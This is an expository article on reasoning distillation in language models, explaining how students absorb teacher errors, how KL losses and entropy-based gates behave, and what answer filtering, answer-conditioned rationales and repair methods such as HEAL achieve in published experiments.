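# Teacher errors in reasoning distillation, and whether uncertainty gates stop them

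## How a student model learns its teacher's mistakes

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and tested it on handwritten digits and speech recognition. Reasoning distillation applies the idea to language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer it. The teacher writes out its steps, called a rationale or chain of thought, and the student trains on that text, on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each word of it, or on both. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used its written solutions to train much smaller models (Fang, Lu and colleagues, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, 2026).

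The basic recipe is open-loop, meaning that nothing checks during training whether the teacher's output is reliable, so a student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skill. One proposed remedy is a gate, a rule that weakens or drops the teacher's signal wherever the teacher looks uncertain. GateKD, for example, weights every teacher signal by its entropy, a measure of how spread out the teacher's predictions are. How much a gate can help depends on how the training loss handles a wrong signal and what kinds of mistakes teachers make.

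### The losses

The simplest form is fine-tuning on rationales. Lee, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Mentor-KD*, describe the usual pipeline: append "Let's think step by step" to a question, let the teacher write a rationale, prompt it again for a final answer, and turn question, rationale and answer into a training example (usually after discarding rationales that end in a wrong answer). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning raises the student's probability for the tokens the teacher wrote. For a question $x$ and teacher text $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the loss is

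$$L = -\sum_{t} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the student's probability and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the teacher wrote "7 × 8 = 54", the loss goes down as the student's probability of "54" goes up.

A single written token hides how close the runners-up were. Soft labels keep that information: the student trains on the teacher's full probability distribution. Fang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. A model computes such probabilities from raw scores, or logits, $z_k$, through the softmax function

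$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

in which $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them, so that small differences among unlikely options count for more. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards.

Soft labels can carry a lot of information from teacher to student. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a small one that made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's small probabilities for "3" on pictures of other digits carried enough information about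 what a 3 looks like. Soft labels can pass on a teacher's misjudgements in the same way.

The loss for soft labels is the cross-entropy $L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, with teacher probabilities $p$ and student probabilities $q$. Its effect on the student is easiest to see in the gradient on the logits. Since $\log q_k = z_k - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$ at temperature 1, the derivative of $\log q_k$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1 - q_i$ when $k = i$ and $-q_i$ otherwise. Weight these by the $p_k$, which add up to one, and the result is

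$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

or $(q_i - p_i)/T$ at other temperatures. Training moves each logit against its gradient. Every token that has less probability under the student than under the teacher goes up, every token that has more comes down, and the movement stops when the two distributions agree. The correct answer appears nowhere in the expression. Fine-tuning on written rationales is the special case in which $p$ puts probability 1 on the token the teacher wrote.

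The distillation loss includes the correct answer only if someone adds it. Hinton and colleagues recommend a second loss term for the correct label where one exists, and Fang and colleagues write the combined loss as cross-entropy with the true label plus $\lambda$ times the distance from the teacher. At temperature 1, setting the combined gradient to zero gives $q = (y + \lambda p)/(1 + \lambda)$, where $q$ is the student's distribution, $p$ is the teacher's, and $y$ puts probability 1 on the true label. With $\lambda = 1$, the student ends up halfway between the true label and the teacher. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much less weight on the labels than on the teacher, which leaves the student even closer to the teacher when the teacher is wrong. In a rationale, the label usually covers only the final answer. The hundreds of tokens before it have no known correct value,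 so the corrective term is missing from most of the text.

Papers on distillation often state the loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions. It comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Forward KL equals the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy. The teacher's entropy doesn't depend on the student, so the gradient is again $q_i - p_i$. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) warns that a low forward KL doesn't show that the teacher clearly preferred any token. In one experiment with a 1-billion-parameter student, forward KL was low at positions where teacher and student were both close to uniform over the vocabulary, because the cross-entropy and the teacher's entropy were both large and nearly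 cancelled.

For reverse KL, the gradient on the logits is $q_i\,[\log(q_i/p_i) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)]$. It also contains only the two models' probabilities and vanishes when they match. The two directions differ in how the student approaches that match, and in the compromise it makes when it is too small to match its teacher exactly. Forward KL is large whenever the student gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, so it spreads the student's probability over all such tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that reverse KL penalises tokens that are unlikely under the teacher but ignores the teacher's options that the student never produces.

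The direction of the KL loss affects which errors the student learns. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student had to look up numbers from memorised tables and chain the lookups together. With reverse KL, the student learned the format perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong (0135 where the table had 8135). With forward KL from the same teacher, it learned the numbers. That teacher was correct, but the loss doesn't distinguish true facts from false ones, so forward KL would probably also make it easier for a student to learn a false fact that it would never have produced unprompted. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) found that reverse KL gave students higher average accuracy than forward KL but a sharper, less varied distribution. In one run, a student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on a mathematics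 test during later reinforcement learning.

Both kinds of training so far use text that the student did not write. At test time the student must continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation closes that gap: the student writes, and a frozen teacher scores every token. In the form that *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) uses, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim q} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

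where $y \sim q$ means that the student samples the text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that its gradient amounts to reinforcement learning with a weight of $1 + \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$ on each sampled token. The constant averages out, which leaves the difference between the two log-probabilities. A token becomes more likely if the teacher rates it above the student's own estimate, and a wrong token that the teacher rates highly gets the same encouragement as a right one. One variant shows the teacher the reference solution before it scores. The truth then shapes $p$ through the teacher's prompt, and the loss itself stays as it was.

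### Kinds of teacher error

The most obvious error is a wrong final answer. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 reached 58% accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning. That is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A program can find these errors when there is an answer key.

Checking the final answer cannot find a wrong step in a rationale that still ends in the right answer. Two errors may cancel out, or later steps may not use a false statement. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems. For two collections of olympiad-level problems, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. *Step-KTO* (2025) reports 27.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, as judged by another language model. Newer models do better, though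 the figures are not directly comparable. *EngTrace* (2025) found errors in the written arithmetic of 0.6% to 14.3% of recent models' correct engineering answers, but its automatic check passes a solution that misstates a rule and then computes the right number.

Some of the wrong steps in a student's reasoning do not come from its teacher. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled medical rationales into an 8-billion-parameter student and had another model judge each step before and after training. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of wrong steps also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same order, and judged 2.4% of the teacher's steps wrong. Copying alone could not make the student so much worse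 than its teacher. Jiang and colleagues say the student learned the form of expert explanation without reliable grounds for each claim. The increase was smaller in students of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a weaker 7-billion-parameter model made fewer wrong steps after training, so the result does not simply extend to smaller students. Still, because some errors arise in the student, a gate on the teacher cannot prevent all of them.

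Errors also differ in whether they recur. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give an example of a scattered error. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, depending only on the random seed. A systematic error recurs every time, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception. To separate the two kinds, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's top answer with fifteen more drawn at random, and counted an error as self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. Across nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A bigger teacher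 should therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them should be systematic.

### What averages out and what does not

A student can be better than its teacher because of the loss it is trained with. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a student with unlimited data and capacity learns exactly the average distribution of its sources. If it samples from that distribution, it does no better than the best source. But if it always picks the most likely option, as it effectively does at very low temperature, it takes a majority vote over everything it saw.

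A student that copies its teacher's answer probabilities perfectly and then always picks the most likely answer removes the teacher's random errors but amplifies its systematic ones. Suppose the teacher answers a certain type of question correctly 52% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 12% of the time. The student is then right every time. If the teacher instead gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the student is wrong every time, and so does worse than its teacher.

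Experiments support the favourable half of this. Zhang and colleagues trained two small chess models on games by human players, one on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300. At near-zero temperature, both models played at a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had about 20% of the facts right and made errors independently of the others. The model answered more than 80% of queries correctly. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote is not guaranteed to correct them.

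Reasoning distillation usually uses repeated samples from one teacher instead of samples from many teachers. Averaging over them removes only the errors that vary from sample to sample. A second teacher from a different family would help more. Tan and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made a self-consistent error. Lee and colleagues note that students sometimes outscore their teachers on particular reasoning tasks, but many of these students train on rationales already checked against an answer key, so averaging cannot fully explain their higher scores.

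### How small errors compound

Even a modest error rate per step adds up over a long rationale. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $t$ steps is entirely right with probability $p^t$. For ten steps at 97% this gives $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$, so about one chain in four contains a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the length at which the success rate falls to $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln p$. The success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 23 steps at 97%. A student that copies those two extra percentage points of error from its teacher can therefore complete chains only a third as long at the same success rate.

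The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that no mistake is ever repaired. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that only requires looking up numbers in a supplied table and keeping a running sum. Nearly all their models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best one, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text and part from the errors in it, since accuracy dropped further when the experimenters planted wrong sums in the model's earlier turns. Models that reasoned at length before each answer were largely unaffected by such errors. Teachers also become less accurate when they work from flawed text. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher's accuracy in continuing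 a student's flawed solution fell from 82% to 29% when it had to start from a long stretch of that solution.

Self-correction can reduce errors, but not reliably. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models which reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a far more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. Distillation can also impair self-correction. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes students that reached a correct intermediate result, began a needless check ("Wait, let me verify") and switched to a wrong conclusion. Given the same text to continue, the teachers stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time. The 74% figure also counts only flawless chains, so the share of correct final answers can be higher, since some flawed chains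 still reach the correct answer.

### Entropy and gates

A gate needs some signal of when to distrust the teacher, and the usual choice is predictive entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of options, when all are equally likely. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, convert it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

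$$c(p) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log |V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The scale is lopsided in practice. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a teacher split evenly between two continuations still scores about 0.94, so a threshold that sounds strict may block very little.

A hard gate passes the teacher's signal if the teacher's confidence reaches a threshold and blocks it otherwise. A soft gate multiplies the signal by a weight between 0 and 1, which may be the confidence itself. The threshold can also depend on the student's confidence. Sengupta and colleagues use a hard gate that equals 1 when the teacher's confidence $c(p)$ is at least the student's, $c(q)$, and a soft gate $\sigma(c(p) - c(q) - m)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $m$ is a margin. Their gate chooses between forward and reverse KL instead of blocking the signal. When a weight $g$ depends only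 on the teacher, the gradient becomes $g\,(q_i - p_i)$, so the gate changes the size of the teacher's push but not its direction.

In this example, the correct answer to a sum is 14. The teacher assigns probability to 12, 14 and 15, and the student starts with one-third on each. The table compares two such teachers and measures their confidence relative to $\log 3$, the maximum entropy for three options. The push on 14 is the teacher's probability for 14 minus the student's.

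| | Wrong teacher | Right teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for 12, 14, 15 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.154 | 1.067 |
| Confidence | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Push on 14 without a gate | −0.313 | +0.117 |
| Push on 14, weighted by confidence | −0.269 | +0.003 |

Without a gate, the wrong teacher pushes the student away from 14 nearly three times as hard as the right teacher pushes it towards 14. The confidence weight raises the ratio to about eighty to one. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 would let the error through at full strength and discard the correct signal.

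These numbers were chosen to show the gate failing, and it would do better with others. A wrong teacher with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 also scores 0.03, and the gate correctly ignores it. But entropy depends only on the shape of the distribution. If the 0.97 moves from 12 to 14, the teacher goes from wrong to right, but the confidence is still 0.86. High entropy is just as ambiguous, because a teacher may spread its probability over several acceptable continuations. Sengupta and colleagues also concede that entropy from a single pass cannot distinguish real ambiguity from hallucination.

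So a gate's usefulness depends on how often a teacher's errors come with high entropy, which researchers measure with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and 0.5 means the score is no better than guessing. For the two teachers in the table, the AUROC would be 0.

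Farquhar and colleagues compared uncertainty measures across 30 combinations of models and tasks, mostly factual questions. Entropy computed from the probabilities of whole answers, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, averaged 0.691. Their own measure, semantic entropy, first groups sampled answers by meaning, and it averaged 0.790. These averages mix scattered (inconsistent) errors with systematic (self-consistent) ones, which Tan and colleagues tested separately on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, often worse than chance. A score based on token probabilities, which is closer to what a gate computes during training, ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent errors and from 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones.

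## Keeping only rationales that reach the right answer

When a task has an answer key, the easiest way to guard against a teacher's errors is to discard rationales whose final answers don't match the key. Mentor-KD, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2024, is a useful early case because many of its students were T5 and Flan-T5 models with only 80 or 250 million parameters. Its teacher, GPT-3.5, is long obsolete, but the filter is still standard, and GateKD later used Mentor-KD as a comparison.

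### The Mentor-KD pipeline

Filtering leaves less training data. GPT-3.5, the teacher in Mentor-KD, answered only 58.07% of StrategyQA questions correctly, so about two in five of its rationales were discarded. Because it ran on OpenAI's servers, its full token probabilities were also unavailable as soft labels. Mentor-KD gets additional rationales and soft labels from a mentor, a model between the teacher and student in size that is trained on only one task.

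GPT-3.5 first writes several rationales for each training question, and the filter keeps those that end in the right answer. The mentor fine-tunes on what is left. (For the smallest students it was a T5 or Flan-T5 of 780 million parameters.) It then writes three rationales of its own for every training question, including questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and these go through the same filter. The student trains on both sets mixed together, with no mark of which model wrote what, and on the mentor's soft labels. The joint loss is

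$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{rationale}} + \lambda \sum_k p^m_k \log \frac{p^m_k}{p^s_k}$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the kept rationales. The second is the forward KL between the mentor's distribution $p^m$ and the student's $p^s$, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The values of $\lambda$ tried for the small students ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.

At temperature 1, the student's target is again a mixture, with weight $1-\lambda$ on the token in the kept rationale and weight $\lambda$ on the mentor's distribution. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, the rationale has "14", and the mentor assigns "12" a probability of 0.5. The student's target for "12" is then 0.15, because the answer check filters only the rationales and not the mentor's probabilities.

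### Scores above the teacher's

In Tracking Shuffled Objects, three people swap balls and the model must work out who holds which ball at the end. GPT-3.5 got 64.00% right. The 80-million-parameter T5 student got 79.56% right with Mentor-KD, compared with 39.11% when it trained only on GPT-3.5's filtered rationales. On arithmetic, the same student solved only 8.67% of the word problems in SVAMP, while GPT-3.5 solved 75.14%.

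The table gives the results for the Flan-T5 models, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of the mentor's rationales that passed the filter on the training questions.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Mentor, 780M | Student, 80M | Mentor's rationales kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 58.1 | 64.5 | 60.0 | 91.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4 | 79.4 | 49.0 | 99.4 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 79.6 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 60.8 |
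| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 75.1 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 74.2 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 64.0 | 90.2 | 82.7 | 88.4 |
| Date Understanding | 82.0 | 88.3 | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 68.0 | 65.3 | 58.7 | 98.0 |

Lee and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time. On the ball-swapping task, the small T5 student still reached 76.00% without soft labels. Without rationale distillation from the mentor, it scored 32.89%, about chance level for three options. So nearly all of the improvement came from the mentor's rationales. Soft labels mattered more on Last Letter Concatenation, where a model must join the last letters of several words. Removing them lowered the same student's score by 4.67 points.

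A student can therefore end up with a lower error rate than its teacher, at least on a narrow and regular task. The filter checked GPT-3.5's final answers against an answer key, which kept its wrong answers to 36% of the puzzles out of the training data. The student's lower error rate therefore doesn't show that distillation itself cancels a teacher's errors. Lee and colleagues trained no student on the unfiltered rationales, so their results can't separate the filter's effect from that of other factors.

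Other differences also favoured the student. It had trained on 525 puzzles of the same type, while GPT-3.5 answered without seeing any examples. GPT-3.5 made some of its errors by not committing to an answer. Asked whether Jesus would understand the Easter Bunny, it wrote a sensible discussion and concluded that it depends, but the correct answer in the key was no. Any student that learns to end with yes or no has an advantage on such questions. The small students also trained on up to six rationales per question, compared with three in the plain baseline, and their scores come from the training epoch that did best on the test set.

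### What the filter misses

The last column of the table points to a weakness in the filter. On the ball-swapping task, the mentor did about as well on training puzzles as on new ones, so it had learned the task. On SVAMP, 74.2% of its rationales on training questions passed the filter, but it solved only 14.0% of the test problems. The most likely explanation is memorization. The mentor had already trained on many of these questions with their answers, so it could repeat an answer regardless of the rationale it wrote.

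Tasks with few options have a similar problem even when nothing has been memorised. Suppose a teacher knows the answers to a share $k$ of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/2$. If its accuracy is 58%, it knows 16% of the answers and guesses another 42% correctly, so 72% of the rationales that pass the filter end in a lucky guess. With three options and 64% accuracy, the share is 28%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real teachers don't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, and GPT-3.5 also loses accuracy by refusing to choose. Still, passing the filter is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning on StrategyQA than on arithmetic, where a random number almost never matches the key.

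Right answers from wrong steps also occur in mathematics, as the annotations in *ProcessBench* showed. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. In one type, the "miracle step", the model completes a crucial step or arrives at the answer with no logical connection that the annotators could find.

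The filter is weaker still on text from a model that is itself a distilled student, as Mentor-KD's mentor is. Jiang and colleagues found that their medical student made more wrong steps after distillation, even on the 784 questions it answered correctly both before and after. On those questions, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, and an answer filter would have passed every rationale. Their student had 8 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Mentor-KD's mentor, and it worked in medicine, where a long explanation can contain wrong steps and still end in the right short answer. Wrong steps are less likely to get past the filter in a puzzle where every swap must be right for the answer to be right.

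### What the filter costs

The filter also changes which questions the student sees. If a teacher solves one question in 90% of its attempts and a second question in 10%, the first contributes nine times as many rationales to the training set. With six attempts per question, the second has a 53% chance ($0.9^6$) of contributing none.

Sampling more solutions helps only up to a point. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 solutions from Qwen3-32B for each of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2025. For four of the problems (about 13%), every solution was wrong. A filter that keeps only correct solutions drops these problems, although the student could probably learn the most from them.

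These drawbacks may explain why filtering sometimes helps so little. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on training data for reasoning, usually with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none improved the student significantly. Sampling up to sixteen answers per question did help. A teacher as strong as DeepSeek-R1 produces fewer wrong answers to remove, so the result doesn't show that Mentor-KD's filter was unnecessary.

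### Showing the teacher the answer

The common way to recover problems lost to this filter is to tell the teacher the correct answer and ask for a rationale that leads to it. STaR (2022) did this for questions that a model had failed. *Beyond Answers* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) did it for every question. Its method, TinyLLM, uses two teachers, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each teacher sees the question, the options and the correct option before it explains. Flan-T5 students of 80 to 780 million parameters then learn three tasks, each marked by a prefix: give the answer, explain like the first teacher, and explain like the second. The total loss is the answer loss plus a weighted loss for each teacher's explanations.

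Showing the teachers the correct answer seemed to help. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, the largest student scored 73.9% with the full method, 71.7% when the teachers generated rationales without the answer, and 70.3% with ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. TinyLLM's teachers were weak, averaging 64.5% and 59.9%, so without the correct answer they would often have generated rationales for a wrong option.

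Later work on harder problems found the opposite. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems under two prompts, one with only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only rationales with the right final answer, and only for the 935 problems that the model had solved under both prompts. Then they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B in the same way, one on the rationales from each prompt.

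Both training sets had passed the same answer filter. On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on the unaided rationales scored 95.1%, almost the same as the model had scored before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. The loss grew with difficulty, from none at the easiest level of MATH-500 to about 20 points at the two hardest. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, accuracy was 44.4% instead of 71.7%.

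The rationales written with the answer in view were shorter, so length could have explained the difference in scores. Jungseob Lee and colleagues cut each unaided rationale to the length of its counterpart and trained again, and the student still scored 95.0%. The instruction mattered more than whether the model saw the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first and state it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. Supplying the answer in two ways that were more neutral gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

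Their explanation is that the student must search for the answer at test time, so it needs examples drawn from $P(c \mid q)$, the rationales $c$ that a model writes when it sees only the question $q$. A model that also sees the answer $a$ writes from $P(c \mid q, a)$ and doesn't need to search. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of these answer-aided rationales, compared with 26.6% of the unaided ones. The student trained on these learned to state an answer early. It also wrote longer solutions than the other student and failed to reach any answer on 7.4% of the test problems, against 0.4%.

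Two further experiments support this account. Jungseob Lee and colleagues split the harmful training set by whether each rationale stated the answer in its first fifth. A student trained on the 438 early-answer rationales scored 64.2%, and one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Students trained on unaided rationales for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems themselves didn't cause the gap. When the researchers deleted the single line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 rationales, the score rose to 88.8%.

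Other models also tend to argue for whatever answer they receive. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answer in a teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. The teacher ended with that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) reports that a worked solution in the prompt raised Qwen3-4B from 71.7% to 99.2% on AIME 2024, but some of the reasoning behind those answers stayed unresolved.

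In the main experiment, the teacher and the student were the same 8-billion-parameter model, which was already good at the task, so most of the loss came from damage to a skill it already had. The evidence for smaller students is weaker. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's rationales, showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's score by about 7 points on average, but the losses in the three training runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points. A model that started at 79.6% still improved to 82.4% on rationales written with the answer in view, compared with 89.7% without the hint.

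STaR's more cautious method, which shows the model the answer only after it has failed, was less harmful. Adding rationales produced this way to those written without the answer still lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%, so leaving out the hard problems was better than including them with these rationales.

TinyLLM's result fits these findings, because its students choose among options in all six datasets. Jungseob Lee and colleagues found no reliable difference between their students on two multiple-choice tests either. TinyLLM's students also give their answer as a separate task, without having to reason first, so an explanation constructed backwards from the answer can do less harm.

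### Repairing failed attempts

HEAL shows the teacher the answer too, but for the hardest problems it keeps the start of the teacher's own attempt. Its data come from 919 older AIME problems. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, first tries each problem 30 times. If it gets fewer than 15 right, it tries 30 more times with the answer in the prompt. If it got at most one right, HEAL also tries to repair ten of the failed attempts.

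HEAL uses entropy to decide where to repair a failed attempt. It splits the attempt into steps and averages the teacher's predictive entropy over the tokens in each step. It then finds the largest rise from one step to the next within the first third of the attempt and returns to the step before the rise. The teacher keeps everything up to that point, receives the correct answer as a hint, and writes twenty continuations from there.

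Since such continuations may simply jump to the answer, a second measure looks for jumps. For each step $s_t$ it computes

$$R_t = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is high when the teacher gives the step low probability. The denominator is the teacher's remaining uncertainty about the correct answer $a$ after the step, plus a small constant. The ratio is high when an unlikely step suddenly makes the answer look certain. HEAL scores each rationale by its highest ratio, ignoring the last two steps, and drops the 20% with the highest scores. The student trains first on unaided solutions, then with the hinted ones added, then with the repaired ones as well.

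A 14-billion-parameter student trained with HEAL averaged 58.9% over five tests, compared with 51.1% for one trained on ordinary filtered solutions from the same number of attempts. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the scores were 42.6% and 36.5%. These are large improvements, but using entropy to choose where repairs begin accounts for only part of them. The larger student averaged 56.1% when HEAL started its repairs at random points and 54.4% without these repairs. On AIME 2024, it scored 54.0% with entropy-chosen starting points, 50.2% with random ones and 42.3% without these repairs, so most of the benefit of repair on that test didn't depend on where the repair began. The published margins of error cover variation across repeated answers from one trained student, and the 3.8-point difference between entropy-chosen and random starting points is about one of the test's 30 problems.

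The filter for jumps mattered about as much as the repairs. Without it, the average fell to 54.2%. Wenjing Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 30 rationales from each source. It found serious faults in 8 of the repaired rationales before filtering, 3 after filtering, and 1 of the unaided rationales. But it also judged 13 of the 30 rejected rationales acceptable, so the filter discards a good deal of sound reasoning.

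HEAL's success seems to conflict with the loss that Jungseob Lee and colleagues measured for rescued problems. Differences between the students may explain part of this. Lee's could already solve 95% of the test, while HEAL's larger student began at 19% on AIME 2024 and had much more to gain from new problems. HEAL's repaired rationales also begin with reasoning that the teacher wrote before it saw the answer, and the filter removes some of the jumps. No experiment has separated these explanations.

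HEAL also uses entropy for a much easier task than a gate does. It uses the answer key to identify wrong attempts, and entropy only to suggest where they went wrong.

### The options side by side

In October 2026, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues compared several of these treatments on the same questions in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*. The students were three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the teachers were two versions of DeepSeek V4, and the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. The treatments were training on all of the teacher's rationales, only the correct ones, explanations the teacher wrote while shown the answer, and corrected rationales. A corrected rationale keeps the wrong reasoning, and the teacher, now told the right option, continues from it as if it had just noticed a mistake.

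Showing the answer for every question made the students worse, even though this was a multiple-choice test. Unlike TinyLLM's students, these had to write out their reasoning before choosing. Goncharov and colleagues preferred the corrected rationales to the correct-only ones, but they give no score for the correct-only ones, just a training curve. Correcting the errors made very little difference compared with leaving them in. With a limit of 4,096 tokens for reasoning, students scored 52.5% with corrected rationales and 51.6% with the errors left in. With half that limit, the scores were 52.7% and 52.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run per student. At this size, with a strong teacher, the wrong rationales did little measurable harm, and some researchers even train on wrong answers deliberately.

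The method they finally recommend uses entropy to choose questions. Before training starts, two models of about 70 billion parameters give a one-token answer to every question, and the student does the same before each round. The student is then more likely to train on questions where its own entropy is well above that of the larger models, a sign that there is something to learn. Each round also includes 256 answers without reasoning. This method scored 57.2%. Choosing questions at random, with the same added answers, scored 55.1%, so more than half of the improvement over the corrected rationales did not come from using entropy.

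The measurements on the larger models suggest that entropy may be an unreliable way to find errors. Llama 3.3 70B got 47.8% of the one-token answers wrong, and its average entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0126. Even if all the right answers had zero entropy, the wrong ones would have averaged only 0.026. An even split between two options would give about 0.059, so the model must have been confident in a large share of its wrong answers.

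## Training students on wrong reasoning on purpose

Goncharov and colleagues found that they could leave a strong teacher's mistakes in the training data while barely harming the student's performance. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had already gone further. They damaged a teacher's rationales on purpose, in several ways, and measured how much each kind of damage hurt the student's performance.

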